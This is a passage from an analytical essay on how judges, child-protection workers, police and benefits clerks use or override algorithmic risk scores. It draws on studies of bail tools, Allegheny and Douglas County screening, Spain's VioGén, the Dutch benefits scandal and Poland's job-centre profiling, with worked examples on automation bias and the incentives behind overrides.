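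To find out whether these overrides helped, Angelova and colleagues had to estimate what the detained defendants would have done if released. They relied on the court's shift system, which assigns similar defendants to strict or lenient judges more or less by chance. Suppose that, among defendants with low scores, the misconduct rate is 12% for judges who release 80% and 14% for judges who release 90%. Extending that trend to a judge who releases everyone gives 16%, an estimate of the misconduct rate if the court released all of these defendants, as the tool recommends.

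The researchers then compared each judge with the algorithm at her own release rate. For a judge who released 85% of her defendants, they asked how much misconduct there would have been if the algorithm had released the 85% with the lowest scores. Without this step, a judge who was only stricter than the tool's designers could look like a better or worse forecaster than she was.

On average, the misconduct rate was 2.4 percentage points (15%) higher under the judges than it would have been under the algorithm. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of judges did no better than if they had chosen their overrides at random. Angelova and colleagues report the same 90/10 split in the *Review of Economic Studies* version.

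The judges who were better at overriding the tool resembled the rest in demographics, politics and years of experience, although far fewer of them had worked in law enforcement. They overrode the tool about as often, and for defendants who looked similar on paper. Monitoring override rates would therefore not have shown a court which judges were better.

The difference seems to come from how judges used information that the tool didn't have. In a survey, the better judges gave much more weight to mental health, substance abuse and whether the defendant had money. The weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. They also relied too much on an out-of-state address, which predicts little, and too little on the aggravating factors that court staff had noted in the report.

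Weaker judges also overreacted to cases in which a defendant had allegedly committed a serious violent crime while on release. After hearing such a case, they became much more likely to detain other defendants who were low-risk, with no detectable effect on misconduct. They also relied more on money bail, whereas the better judges more often ordered treatment or counselling.

These patterns are suggestive, but "10% of judges" is only about six people, and the estimates for individual judges are too imprecise to identify those six reliably. A court therefore couldn't simply let its best judges override the tool and make the others follow it.

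### A randomised trial in Wisconsin

A randomised trial avoids some of these difficulties. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) report a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a widely used American pretrial tool. The PSA uses a defendant's age and criminal history to score the risks of missed court dates, new crime and new violent crime. A formula then turns the scores into a recommendation for either cash bail or a signature bond, which releases the defendant without any payment.

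In each of 1,891 cases, chance determined whether the judge saw the PSA. Ben-Michael and colleagues list the judge's decisions beside the tool's recommendations in their 2024 preprint:

| | Judge did not see the PSA | Judge saw the PSA |
|---|---|---|
| Both chose a signature bond | 54.1% | 57.3% |
| Both chose cash bail | 15.8% | 18.2% |
| Tool chose cash bail, judge a signature bond | 20.7% | 17.1% |
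| Tool chose a signature bond, judge cash bail | 9.4% | 7.4% |

Seeing the PSA raised agreement from about 70% to 75.5%. It did not make the judge's decisions significantly more accurate.

The researchers could establish this without knowing what the people given cash bail would have done. If defendants are split at random into two groups of 1,000, both groups should contain about the same number of harmless people. If the judge then gives a signature bond to 600 harmless people in one group and 620 in the other, she must have imposed unnecessary cash bail on about 20 fewer harmless people in the second group. Nobody knows whether the number fell from 200 to 180 or from 100 to 80, but the difference is enough to show whether the tool helped.

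Comparing the judge with the tool alone is harder, because the tool didn't set bail for any defendant in the trial. In 9.4% of the cases judges decided without the tool, the judge chose cash bail and the tool would have chosen a signature bond. Only one of the two decisions was right in each of these cases, but the records don't show which. If we use only the cases decided without the tool, the possible difference between the judge's and the tool's error rates therefore spans about 19 percentage points, twice 9.4. Including the cases decided with the tool narrows the range.

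Even with that uncertainty, relying on the tool alone would have led to significantly more unnecessary cash bail than the judge imposed, especially for non-white defendants, without preventing significantly more misconduct. Ben-Michael and colleagues also gave the PSA's inputs to Llama 3, an open language model, and it was too harsh in the same way. Newer models might do better or worse.

Whether the judge is preferable to the tool depends on how bad each mistake is. For missed court dates, the trial data show the judge is preferable if an unnecessary demand for cash bail is at least 1.63 times as bad as wrongly releasing someone without it. For violent crime, the threshold is 0.35 times. Many people would surely say that a violent crime is more than three times as bad as an unnecessary demand for cash bail, which puts their ratio below 0.35. Below that threshold, the trial doesn't show whether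 the judge or the tool is better.

The violence result has another weakness. Only 5% of cases involved new violent crime, so a system that often demands cash bail will make many errors by this measure. The PSA's recommendation also considers the risk that someone will miss court. If it recommends cash bail for someone who would have missed court but not hurt anybody, the recommendation counts as an error when violence is the only outcome measured.

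The preprint uses interim data from about 40% of the trial's cases, and Ben-Michael and colleagues present it as an illustration of their method, not as the trial's final result. They also looked for cases in which showing the judge the PSA would help. Their best rule was to show it only when the risk scores were fairly high and the tool had flagged a risk of violence, but this would have reduced the error rate by only about one percentage point.

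### How a tool can be better and worse than a judge

Angelova and colleagues compared judges in the mid-Atlantic city with an algorithm that released the same number of people. The city's tool would have detained 16% of defendants, and judges detained 17%. Ben-Michael and colleagues compared the Dane County judge with the PSA's actual recommendations. The PSA recommended cash bail in about 36% of cases, but the judge imposed it in only about 25%.

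Both findings could be true of the same tool and judge. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 defendants, 200 would commit misconduct if released. The judge detains 250 people. Following the tool could also mean detaining 250, or 360 with a stricter threshold.

| | Harmless people detained | People released who commit misconduct | Total errors | Total if the second error is three times as bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
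| Judge | 170 | 120 | 290 | 530 |
| Tool, detaining 250 | 150 | 100 | 250 | 450 |
| Tool, detaining 360 | 230 | 70 | 300 | 440 |

The tool forecasts better than the judge because it makes fewer errors of both types when it detains as many people as she does. At its stricter threshold, it makes slightly more errors in total than she does and detains 60 more harmless people. But someone who considers a release that goes wrong three times as bad as a needless detention should prefer the stricter threshold to both the judge and the tool's more lenient threshold.

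The threshold probably doesn't explain the whole difference. The two places had different tools, judges and defendants, and Dane County's judge may have been good. Albright's result doesn't conflict with either study, because she measured whether a recommendation changed judges' decisions, not whether it improved them. Kentucky's judges also had much more room to change their decisions, since the law recommended leniency for 90% of defendants when fewer than a third were getting it.

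### Sentencing, where risk is only one consideration

Judges in Virginia receive risk assessments when they sentence people for felonies. In the abstract of their 2019 working paper, Stevenson and Doleac report that the assessments led to longer sentences for defendants with higher scores and shorter ones for those with lower scores. These changes can offset each other overall. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) detected no improvement in public safety and no fall in incarceration.

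This was partly because judges departed from the recommendations in systematic ways, which Stevenson and Doleac think may reflect other objectives. Such objectives are proper at sentencing, where a judge may consider what the offender deserves as well as the risk he poses. At a bail hearing in the mid-Atlantic city, the law allows a judge to consider only the risk of misconduct. A 19-year-old offender might be more likely to reoffend than a 45-year-old but less to blame for what he did. A judge might therefore give him a shorter sentence than the tool recommends, even if she agrees with its prediction.

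An override at sentencing is therefore much harder to call a mistake. Virginia's judges departed from the tool systematically, which looks more like a policy than carelessness or noise. That policy is not necessarily a good one, since a consistent prejudice would also be systematic.

### Before an election

Many American judges have to win elections, which gives them a reason to worry about a release that goes wrong. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) studied bail judges facing competitive partisan elections. Just before the vote, judges up for re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants, and shortly afterwards they returned to their usual rate.

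These judges probably followed the tool more during campaigns because releasing someone against its advice looks worse then, not because they briefly came to think better of it. Albright mentions a Milwaukee prosecutor who faced calls for his removal after a man on low bail killed someone. The calls came partly because the bail was inconsistent with the man's risk assessment.

Pretrial misconduct changed little while the judges followed the tool more closely. Angelova and colleagues conclude that public scrutiny, at least through elections of this type, doesn't make judges use algorithms more effectively. Judges who often agree with a tool may therefore be protecting themselves.

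### Should judges simply follow the tool?

If most judges make worse decisions when they override a tool, that is a reason for them to stop. The mid-Atlantic judges released about 31,000 defendants in the cases studied, so a misconduct rate 2.4 percentage points lower would have meant roughly 750 fewer cases of misconduct over three and a half years. Alternatively, the court could have released more people without increasing misconduct.

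Anwar, Engberg and colleagues (2024), in *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment*, similarly found that judges who often followed release recommendations released more than three times as many defendants as judges who rarely did, but the defendants assigned to the two groups had no different recidivism rates. Racial disparities in detention were also smaller where judges followed the recommendations more. If the two groups had comparable cases, many of the detentions ordered by judges who rarely followed the recommendations did nothing for public safety.

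The argument for deferring is stronger for bail than for sentencing because the law gives bail judges a single aim that researchers can measure, at least approximately, by recorded misconduct. Angelova and colleagues got similar results when they counted only missed court dates, only new crime or only new violent crime, so the weaker judges weren't just concentrating on the most serious risks. But "new crime" means a new arrest. A judge who knows that the police stop young men on one street far more often than on another, and allows for it, may be right about who is dangerous and still score badly on this measure.

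Even a perfect forecast would not settle how many people to detain. Angelova and colleagues held each judge's release rate fixed to isolate the judge's skill at choosing whom to release. Their result is a reason to trust the tool's ranking of defendants, but not to accept the threshold somebody chose for recommending detention. In Dane County, always following the tool would have meant cash bail for about 36 of every 100 defendants instead of 25.

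Which recommendations judges follow also matters. Anwar and colleagues' evidence is about recommendations to release. The judges who followed recommendations more often before elections were following recommendations to detain, with little apparent benefit. A court could reasonably require a fuller explanation than "flight risk" when a judge detains someone against the tool's advice, and still let judges release people despite a recommendation to detain.

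The second kind of override is also worth keeping because it lets researchers check the tool. In the mid-Atlantic city, judges released about half of the defendants whom the tool recommended detaining, so researchers could see how those people behaved. They were 14.8 percentage points more likely to commit misconduct than the low-risk defendants whom judges released as recommended, which is evidence that the scores helped predict misconduct. If judges had followed every recommendation to detain, the court would have had no such evidence, and judges could have kept jailing harmless people on the advice of a tool that had become too harsh, without anyone finding out.

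## Child protection workers and police who use risk scores

For about two and a half years, a software fault caused the child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, to show its call workers some incorrect risk scores. The workers didn't know about the fault. Researchers later compared the score each worker saw with the correct one, which was not possible in the bail studies.

The scores come from the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which uses county records of earlier reports, criminal justice, public benefits and behavioural health. For each child, the tool predicts whether the county will remove the child from home and whether somebody will report the child again, and it turns each of the two predictions into a rank from 1 to 20. The worker sees only the highest rank, so the score for a family with three children is the highest of six ranks.

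Taking the highest rank pushes scores up. The average rank for a single prediction would be 10.5, but the average score on the screen was about 13 in the records that Cheng and Chouldechova (2022) analysed in *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*. A worker who takes an 18 to mean that a family is among the riskiest 15% is probably overestimating how unusual the family is.

In the years that researchers have studied, the tool also labelled a report a "mandatory screen-in" if any child's rank for removal was among the highest, at 18 or more. This meant that the county should investigate by default. Despite the label, a worker could still close the case if a supervisor approved.

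### What workers did with wrong scores

The fault made the live database return zeros for facts such as the number of earlier reports, so a family with a long history could look like one with none. Most scores were still right or nearly right. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) used the larger errors as a natural experiment. It left out reports that the law required the county to investigate, such as those of sexual abuse, because workers had no choice about them.

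Workers did not simply follow the displayed score, or they would have investigated families with the same displayed score equally often. Among families with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher and around 30% of the rest. The county then opened a case for more than half of the investigated families in the first group and 15% of those in the second, so the extra investigations seem to have been worthwhile.

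This is good evidence that the workers did not blindly defer to the scores, but weaker evidence that they noticed the errors. They had heard the phone call and could open the same county records, where the family's history was correct, so a worker who had not seen the score would also have investigated the riskier families more often.

But the workers weren't ignoring the tool either. The county investigated about 45% of reports both before and after it introduced the score, probably because its staff couldn't handle more, but it chose different families. Among families with a correctly calculated removal rank of 18 or more, the share investigated rose from 58% to 71%.

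Oddly, this share was about the same whether or not the fault had hidden the mandatory label. In a later paper with the same main title, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova suggest two possible reasons. One is that most of these families still had fairly high displayed scores. The other is that working with the tool had taught staff to pay more attention to a family's history, even when a particular score was wrong.

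### Scores that were too high

The results are much less reassuring for errors in the other direction, which gave families a mandatory label by mistake. Workers investigated 57% of these families, compared with 66% of all families with the label. In the terms used earlier, the correct-override rate was 43% and the wrong-override rate about 34%. "Wrong" here means only that the worker departed from a correctly calculated score, and she may still have been right about the family.

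Even this small difference may be due to chance. The later paper includes only 41 reports with a mistaken label, and in a sample that small, a true rate of 66% could easily show up as 57%. Fogliato and colleagues also compared these families with similar ones that had no label, allowing for the month, the worker and the type of allegation. In that comparison, the mistaken label seemed to make an investigation *more* likely, and the resulting investigations less often led to services. That would be automation bias, but the estimates were too imprecise to be sure. The two papers suggest different answers on this point, and 41 cases are too few to decide between them.

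Displayed scores that were too high without triggering a label also made little visible difference to how workers treated families. Cheng and Chouldechova suggest that staff may have cared more about avoiding a missed case than a needless investigation, and that overly high scores may be harder to spot. A score that is too low is probably easier to notice because the file can contradict it, as when a 6 appears beside a dozen earlier reports. There may be no equally obvious fact to contradict a score that is too high.

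The fault did not affect cases at random, which complicates all of these comparisons. Fogliato and colleagues found that they could partly predict the errors from other facts about a case, so families with wrong scores may have differed from the rest in ways that the workers could see but the researchers couldn't.

The workers also kept the racial disparity smaller than the scores alone would have made it. After the county introduced the tool, it investigated 62% of reports involving Black children and 53% of other reports, the same nine-point gap as before. If the displayed scores alone had selected the same overall number of families, the figures would have been 66% and 51%, a gap of 15 points. Workers did not treat the score itself differently for Black children, so the difference came from their use of other facts. The smaller gap doesn't prove that their decisions were better, but studying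 the tool alone would have given the wrong idea of how the county treated families.

### Workers who have never done the job without a score

Many of the call workers in the study by De-Arteaga and colleagues had learned to read the county's records before the tool existed. The researchers therefore asked whether people who had always had a score would manage as well without it.

Cheng and Chouldechova compared 11 senior workers, who had handled at least 300 reports before the tool was introduced and 300 after, with 16 junior workers who had started later. Temporary staff handled the remaining quarter of the reports. Among otherwise similar reports, senior workers were 0.8 percentage points more likely to investigate for each extra point on the displayed score, and junior workers were 1.1 percentage points more likely. From a score of 1 to a score of 20, the increase is about 15 percentage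 points for senior workers and 21 for junior ones.

The less experienced workers' decisions followed the scores more closely, though not hugely so. These workers may have relied on the scores more, or they may have learned to look for the risk factors that the model uses. Cheng and Chouldechova could not tell whether the less experienced workers made worse decisions, because the study had no good measure of which children were really being mistreated.

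The researchers found no evidence that experience affected how well workers corrected wrong scores. Among reports without a mandatory label, those with a displayed score that was too low were more likely to be investigated than those with a correct score of the same size, by 14 percentage points among senior workers and 15 among junior workers. This is encouraging, but it covers only the first two years, when new workers sat alongside colleagues who remembered the old system, and in ten years there may be no such colleagues.

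The county fixed the fault in February 2019. In comparable statistical models of the same data, each additional point on the displayed score was associated with a rise in the chance of investigation of 0.6 percentage points before the repair and 1.9 after it. Workers may have come to trust the score more, but a simpler explanation is that correct scores agreed more often with what workers could already see in the records. A supervisor who looked only at how often workers agreed with the tool could easily mistake this for growing deference.

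### Listening to the meetings in Douglas County

Records of decisions can't show why people departed from a score. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence by using transcripts of meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, where teams of caseworkers decide which reports to investigate. The transcripts cover 207 reports, each discussed for an average of 12 minutes.

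The county's tool used 460 facts to predict whether a child would be removed from home within two years. Randomly chosen teams could see its score, but they were supposed to look only after discussing the case and reaching an assessment. The screen showed a score from 1 to 20 and the percentage of children removed at each score. A score below 9 meant a less than 5% chance of removal, and the top score meant a 35% chance.

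The teams discussed only the score, never the percentages. They took very high and very low scores seriously but found the middle of the scale useless. "That's a very neutral number for me," one caseworker said of a 12. Another team got an 8 for a difficult case and reacted with "eh?" It seemed like a middling number to them, but the percentage on the same screen showed that the chance of removal was under 5%. They never discussed whether 5% is low enough to leave a family alone, which is a question of values.

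Caseworkers looked for faults in the tool only when its score differed from what their team had already decided. Some of their objections were valid, such as that the model took no account of the current report, so the score could not reflect that a child had just been hurt in a fight with his or her mother. Others were mistaken, such as the assumption that the score counted parents' criminal records, which it left out. The caseworkers had received three hours of training, and some admitted that they had not read the materials.

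This is selective adherence, because the score is always calculated without the current report, but the caseworkers raised that problem only when they needed a reason to disagree with the score. Seeing the score last kept it from influencing the team's first assessment, but may have encouraged selective adherence because the team already had a decision to defend.

Eiermann and colleagues found only two cases in which a high score changed a decision. In the first, a team had planned to close a report of physical abuse. After seeing a score of 16, the team reconsidered cuts on the child that might or might not have come from scratching. In the second, a team had decided not to assign a report of sexual abuse because the child already had another open referral. A score of 20 made one caseworker uncomfortable, and they contacted the colleagues handling the other referral so that somebody would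 talk to the family. In both cases, the score prompted the team to reconsider the facts it already had but added no new facts about the allegation.

Only some of the 207 reports went to teams with access to the score, so two changes out of 207 understates the rate. The county had also just introduced the tool, and the caseworkers knew that researchers were recording them. The transcripts are still valuable because they show caseworkers arguing about real families, whereas in a survey the same people might have said that they considered every score carefully.

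### A score in the morning but not in the afternoon

A large county in the western United States began using a similar tool in December 2021. Its computer system could display the score in morning meetings but not in afternoon ones. Haim and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, treated this difference as a natural experiment, with about 130,000 observations, each representing one child in one report.

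They describe the effects as modest. In their main estimates, having the score made teams less likely to investigate reports in the low and medium risk bands, by roughly 9 to 15 percentage points depending on the statistical controls. It had no clear effect on reports in the highest bands. The effects came mostly in the first months and then faded, although staff appeared to consult the score more often. The teams may have absorbed the tool's lessons, or begun to look at the score without paying it much attention.

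The study is weaker than its 130,000 observations suggest, since the main estimates use only 6,845 of them. In a broader set of 12,243 observations from after the launch, morning teams investigated 48% of reports and afternoon teams 37%, which is the opposite direction from the main estimates. The best check would be whether mornings and afternoons differed before the tool was introduced. The abstract says the study does this, but the discussion of limitations says unreliable timestamps made it impossible. It seems safest to conclude that the score had no large and lasting effect, and not to rely on the exact figures.

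Teams also have good reason to depart from this score, because it excludes the current allegation by design. A boy's score is the same whether his teacher reports a broken arm or a dirty shirt, so a team can reasonably investigate the broken arm even if the score is low. The law requires the team to judge whether a child faces an imminent risk of serious harm, whereas the score estimates the chance that the county will remove the child from home within two years.

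Haim and Vaithianathan accept that such cases call for human judgement. But they found that the score predicted removals better than the teams' decisions did, and they suggest that counties could investigate reports with high scores by default unless the team explains why not. The comparison is a bit unfair to the teams, which were not trying to predict removals. Vaithianathan also works at the research centre that helped to develop Douglas County's tool, so readers may want independent evidence before a county adopts the idea. Requiring teams to give reasons still seems sensible, provided that they must also explain a decision not to investigate a serious allegation with a low score.

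### A trial that found fewer injured children

So far the evidence suggests that child protection workers use scores selectively and often leave their decisions unchanged. Scores can still help children. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) report a randomised trial (n = 4,681) in which giving workers a score reduced hospital admissions for child injuries by 21%. Admissions related to maltreatment fell most among disadvantaged groups, and the agency placed Black children under less surveillance.

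This study deserves more weight than the others on whether scores help children. The tool was assigned at random, so the two groups should have been similar. The outcome data also came from hospitals, and an injury such as a broken leg depends less on caseworkers' opinions than a removal or an opened case does. Removals and opened cases are partly the agency's own decisions, so a tool can appear accurate by predicting what the agency will do.

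The trial doesn't contradict the other studies, because they mostly measured whether workers followed the score. Suppose an agency investigates 450 of every 1,000 reports whether or not it uses a score, and that 20 of the children later go to hospital with an injury when it doesn't use one. Preventing four of those injuries would be a 20% fall. The agency could in principle do this by swapping four investigations for four others, and hardly anybody reading the transcripts would notice. But the agency would have to choose those four families extraordinarily well, so this is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

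Notes from the workers' discussions suggest another explanation. Workers who had the score seem to have focused on information that complemented it. If a number already summarises a family's history, a team can spend less of its 12 minutes counting old reports and more on what the caller recently saw. On this view, a good reviewer may use a score heavily without agreeing with it very often. Grimon and Mills estimate that workers and algorithm combined would do better than the algorithm alone, which fits this explanation.

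A score that arrives at the end of the discussion, as in Douglas County, has less chance to work this way. That could be one reason the results differ, but the places, tools and staff differed too. The 21% is also a relative figure from a single trial. Serious injuries are presumably rare among the children concerned, so a few more or fewer admissions could change it noticeably. Another trial with the same result would make the case much stronger.

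### VioGén and two misleading figures

Spanish police have used a system called VioGén since 2007 to assess the risk to women who report violence by a partner or former partner. An officer answers a set of questions, and the software turns the answers into a risk level, which helps determine how much protection the woman gets. Until 2025 the levels were negligible, low, medium, high and extreme. The officer may raise the level but not lower it.

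Critics often point out that officers reportedly keep the risk level VioGén assigns in about 95% of cases, and that 55 of the victims in a review of 98 killings had been rated at negligible or low risk. Police may well have trusted a low rating in some cases where the woman was then killed, but neither figure shows how often this happened.

The 95% is an agreement rate, so, like the override rates discussed earlier, it can't show how many wrong levels officers corrected. Officers also supply the answers that the software uses to calculate the level. An officer who already thinks a woman is in great danger may record the threats and injuries in a way that produces a high level. The officer would then have no reason to change the level, because it would partly reflect the officer's own judgement.

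The 55 killings are 56% of those reviewed, which sounds as if VioGén did worse than a coin toss. Whether it did depends on how many women had those ratings. As a hypothetical example, suppose that VioGén assessed 100,000 women and rated 80,000 of them as negligible or low risk:

| Rating | Women assessed | Killed | Killed per 100,000 women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible or low | 80,000 | 55 | 69 |
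| Medium or above | 20,000 | 43 | 215 |

In this example, women with the higher ratings were about three times as likely to be killed, so the score helped predict who was at risk even though most of the victims had low ratings. If police guard the women with high ratings and save some of them, that success raises the share of victims with low ratings.

None of this excuses the individual failures. Fifty-five women died after a system had put them in its lowest categories, and an organisation should examine every such case. To find out whether officers wrongly deferred to the system, an investigator would have to look at what they knew at the time, including whether the file contained a threat that the system's questions didn't cover, and whether the officer thought the level was too low but left it unchanged. The investigator would also need files on women with the same ratings who were not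 killed, because someone who knows that a woman was killed can find warning signs in almost any file. Ideally, experienced officers would read both sets without seeing the ratings or outcomes.

In 2025 Spain replaced the system with VioGén 2, which abolished the negligible level, so every woman with an open case is now rated at least low risk. This removes a label that could have led an officer to think there was nothing to worry about. But by itself it doesn't help anyone tell which women rated low risk are in danger. If the new system had rated the same 98 victims and only the label had changed, 55 of them would still have been in the lowest category.

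### Comparing the settings

| Setting | Who decides | What the score leaves out | Freedom to depart from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allegheny County | One call worker | What the caller says | Free, except that closing a case with a mandatory label needs a supervisor's approval |
| Douglas County | A team | The current report, parents' criminal records, custody arrangements | Free, though a supervisor may review the decision |
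| Western US county | A supervisor and up to three caseworkers | The current allegation | Free |
| VioGén | A police officer | Whatever the questions don't cover | The officer may raise the level but not lower it |

Working in a team may protect people from following a score blindly, since one sceptical member is enough to raise a doubt. Haim and Vaithianathan think group discussion makes automation bias less of a concern. But teamwork can't be essential, because Allegheny's call workers made the first decision alone and still departed from many wrong scores. Teams also have a weakness, since members in Douglas County helped one another find reasons to ignore a score they didn't like.

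Information that the model lacks is probably more important. In all three American counties, staff had a fresh report about the child, so they could check the prediction against more than the records it was based on. A VioGén officer has a harder task. She can see and hear how frightened the woman is, but she has already turned much of what she knows into answers on the form. If the questions cover the case well, she has little else to check the result against.

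Reviewers also need time to use what they know. Workers in Allegheny spent an average of 25 to 35 minutes handling each call, including the report for the supervisor, so they had time to look up the family's history. Teams in the western county had no more than about 15 minutes for each report. None of these studies varied the time while keeping everything else the same, so they can't show how many more errors reviewers would catch with another ten minutes.

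The rules can also restrict staff only when they want to treat a case as less risky than its score suggests. Spanish officers can't lower a level, and in Allegheny a worker needed approval to close a case with a mandatory label but not to investigate a family with a score of 2. A needless investigation frightens a family and, in a county that already investigates as many reports as it can, may take the place of a visit to a child who needed one. Somebody who thinks a missed case is far worse than a false alarm may still find these rules reasonable.

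## Workload, blame and the cost of disagreeing

A reviewer who has good judgement and doesn't especially trust computers may still agree with almost every score, because her employer has made agreeing quicker and safer than disagreeing. She may have to justify her decision in writing only when she overrides the score. She may get into trouble for clearing a fraudster, yet never hear about the honest claimant whose money she stopped. Training her to be more sceptical would do little to change these pressures.

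### What fits into 2.1 minutes

Suppose a benefits office has software that flags 200 claims a day and one reviewer who works seven hours. Without breaks, she has 2.1 minutes per claim. If a proper check takes 15 minutes, she can do 28 a day, and the office would need eight reviewers to check all 200. Allegheny's call workers spent 25 to 35 minutes on each call.

Disagreeing takes time too. Say she needs one minute to read each claim and ten minutes to write up an override, while agreeing takes one click. Reading uses 200 minutes, which leaves 220 for writing, enough for 22 overrides. In the benefits office imagined earlier, 86% of the flags were wrong, which would be 172 of these 200. Even if she recognised every wrong flag, she could correct only 22 of them, a correct-override rate of 13%. A researcher who saw only her decisions might wrongly conclude that she had severe automation bias.

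Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) argue in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (*Philosophy & Technology*) that a person shows automation bias only if she could reasonably have obtained the evidence against the system's output. They apply this to Lavender, a system that the Israeli military used in Gaza to produce lists of potential targets. Evidence suggests that analysts sometimes spent only a few seconds on each target. If the analysts had no realistic chance to check, then on this account the resulting deaths were due to wrongful use of the system, not automation bias. Calling it wrongful use shifts attention from the analysts to whoever set the pace of their work.

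Spatola (2026) argues in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* that time pressure, productivity targets and approval from superiors can make it rational to rely on a system. His article is an opinion piece, but it draws on his own experiments. In one line of that research, systems that gave direct answers were associated with growing reliance, which later left people less able to spot even obvious errors. If an agency buys software to save time and then raises reviewers' targets to match, reviewers lose the time they need for checking.

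### Who has to explain a decision

Kentucky's judges had to give a reason only if they departed from the recommendation, and Allegheny's workers needed approval only to close a case with a mandatory label. Rules like these can prevent careless overrides. But as Jovchevski and colleagues point out, demanding extensive justification also makes the system's output the default and disagreement burdensome. It can also mislead supervisors, because if they read only the overrides, they will see when reviewers wrongly disagreed with the system but miss every case in which they wrongly agreed.

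Disagreeing with an algorithm can also put a reviewer's career at risk. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers, many of whom did not think tools like COMPAS predicted behaviour particularly reliably. They still preferred to use the tools because this reduced the personal and professional risks of their decisions. Doctors who depart from the recommendations of NarxCare, an American system that scores patients' risk of misusing prescription drugs, may get a reputation as "overprescribers" and could even lose their licences.

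A reviewer has less to fear from a mistake that nobody is likely to discover. Suppose she is 80% sure that a fraud flag is wrong. If she clears the claim and it was fraudulent, there is a 50% chance that her manager finds out, which would cause her 20 units of trouble. If she upholds the flag and the claimant was honest, there is only a 10% chance that anyone finds out, and that would cause her only 5 units of trouble because the software made the same mistake.

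expected trouble from overriding = 0.2 × 0.5 × 20 = 2

expected trouble from agreeing = 0.8 × 0.1 × 5 = 0.4

Agreeing is five times safer for her, even though she thinks the flag is probably wrong. On these figures, a reviewer who cared only about protecting herself would agree unless she was more than 95% sure that the flag was wrong. Many officials would do the right thing anyway, but relying on that is unwise. Albright's evidence from Kentucky and the study of judges before elections both suggest that blame affects real decisions.

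The 10% is low partly because reviewers often don't learn how a case ended. An honest claimant may not appeal, and if he does, another department may handle the appeal and never tell the reviewer the result.

Accountability can improve decisions, depending on what people are accountable for. Jovchevski and colleagues describe research by Skitka and colleagues in which people made fewer errors of commission and omission when they were accountable for their accuracy or overall performance. Other forms of accountability did not have this effect. A manager who checks only how many cases a reviewer has closed is therefore unlikely to reduce these errors.

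### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority used a risk model to select childcare benefit applications for manual checks, so its staff were part of the process that led to false fraud accusations against tens of thousands of families. According to O'Sullivan, the government had presented the system as a way to replace officials' discretionary judgement with objective, data-driven scoring. This made it awkward for staff to override a score, because doing so brought back the discretion that the government wanted to remove.

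O'Sullivan also writes that the system was set up to recover money, with no matching instruction to protect due process. The state gained when an accusation was right, but the family bore all the harm when it was wrong. An organisation in that position has little financial reason to pay for longer checks, since most of the benefit would go to outsiders.

The usefulness of a manual check depended on what the tax authority told its staff about why the model had picked an application, which O'Sullivan's account doesn't cover. An official who knows only that an application is "high risk" can't test the model's reasons. She can search the file for something wrong, and in a complicated file she may well find something, such as a missing signature. If she knew that dual nationality or a low income had raised the score, she could discount it.

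Withholding the reason a case was selected for review isn't always harmful. DWP withholds it from the staff who check Universal Credit advances, but it mixes in random requests, which keeps staff from assuming that every request is suspect. Without random requests, an official would know that the model had flagged every file she received, but she couldn't judge how strong a reason for suspicion that was.

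Amnesty International's *Automating Suspicion* (2026), which covers the Netherlands and eight other countries, says that having a human in the loop is not a sufficient safeguard. It calls on states to ban risk profiling altogether in social security, migration and law enforcement. The Dutch scandal clearly supports the first point, since the manual checks did not prevent it. It is weaker support for a ban, because it can't show how many false accusations officials would have stopped with good information, enough time and managers who wanted them to disagree.

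### Poland's three profiles

From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three groups, called profiles. The software did not use machine learning. It took eight facts, such as age and education, from existing records, and a clerk asked another 16 questions in an interview. The clerk had to choose each answer from a fixed list. The list for the main obstacle to returning to work had 22 options, according to HIIG, a German internet research institute. The software gave points for the answers, and a hidden formula turned the points into a profile.

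A person's profile determined what help they could get. People in profile II could apply for the widest range, including training and subsidised jobs. People in profile III were not entitled to any of the regular programmes, and the alternatives were rarely available in practice. According to HIIG, 2% of the unemployed were in profile I, 65% in profile II and 33% in profile III, so the software excluded about a third of them from most help.

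Clerks made the final decision and could change the profile, but they corrected fewer than 4% of profiles (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022, *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer*).

Neither the job centres' opinion of the system nor the quality of the software explains this. In an official evaluation reported in AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, 44% of local job centres said profiling was useless in their daily work, and 80% wanted the system changed. Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska (2021), in *Are the algorithms misleading?*, found that the software used unreliable data and misapplied a psychometric model, and that its designers had fitted the formula to their prior assumptions rather than to the results of their analysis.

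One of those assumptions was how many people should end up in each profile. The labour ministry tuned the formula to put 20% of people in profile I, 60% in profile II and 20% in profile III. It later changed the target to 15%, 70% and 15%, and estimated that the change would affect more than a tenth of the unemployed. HIIG's figures suggest that the software could miss such targets by a wide margin. Still, a clerk who moved someone from profile III to profile II was disagreeing with a plan for rationing help as well as with the software's judgement of that person.

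Help was scarce. In 2011, fewer than 13% of registered unemployed people took part in any of the programmes. Local job centres had a lot of freedom to decide who got a place, and the ministry introduced profiling partly to regain control over those choices. A clerk who almost never changed a profile was arguably doing what the ministry intended.

The rules also discouraged changes. A clerk had to justify changing the computer's profile but not accepting it, and HIIG reports that the rules made it difficult to change a person's category. The law added some time pressure by requiring job centres to set a profile without delay after registration, a duty quoted in a ruling by Poland's constitutional court, the Trybunał Konstytucyjny.

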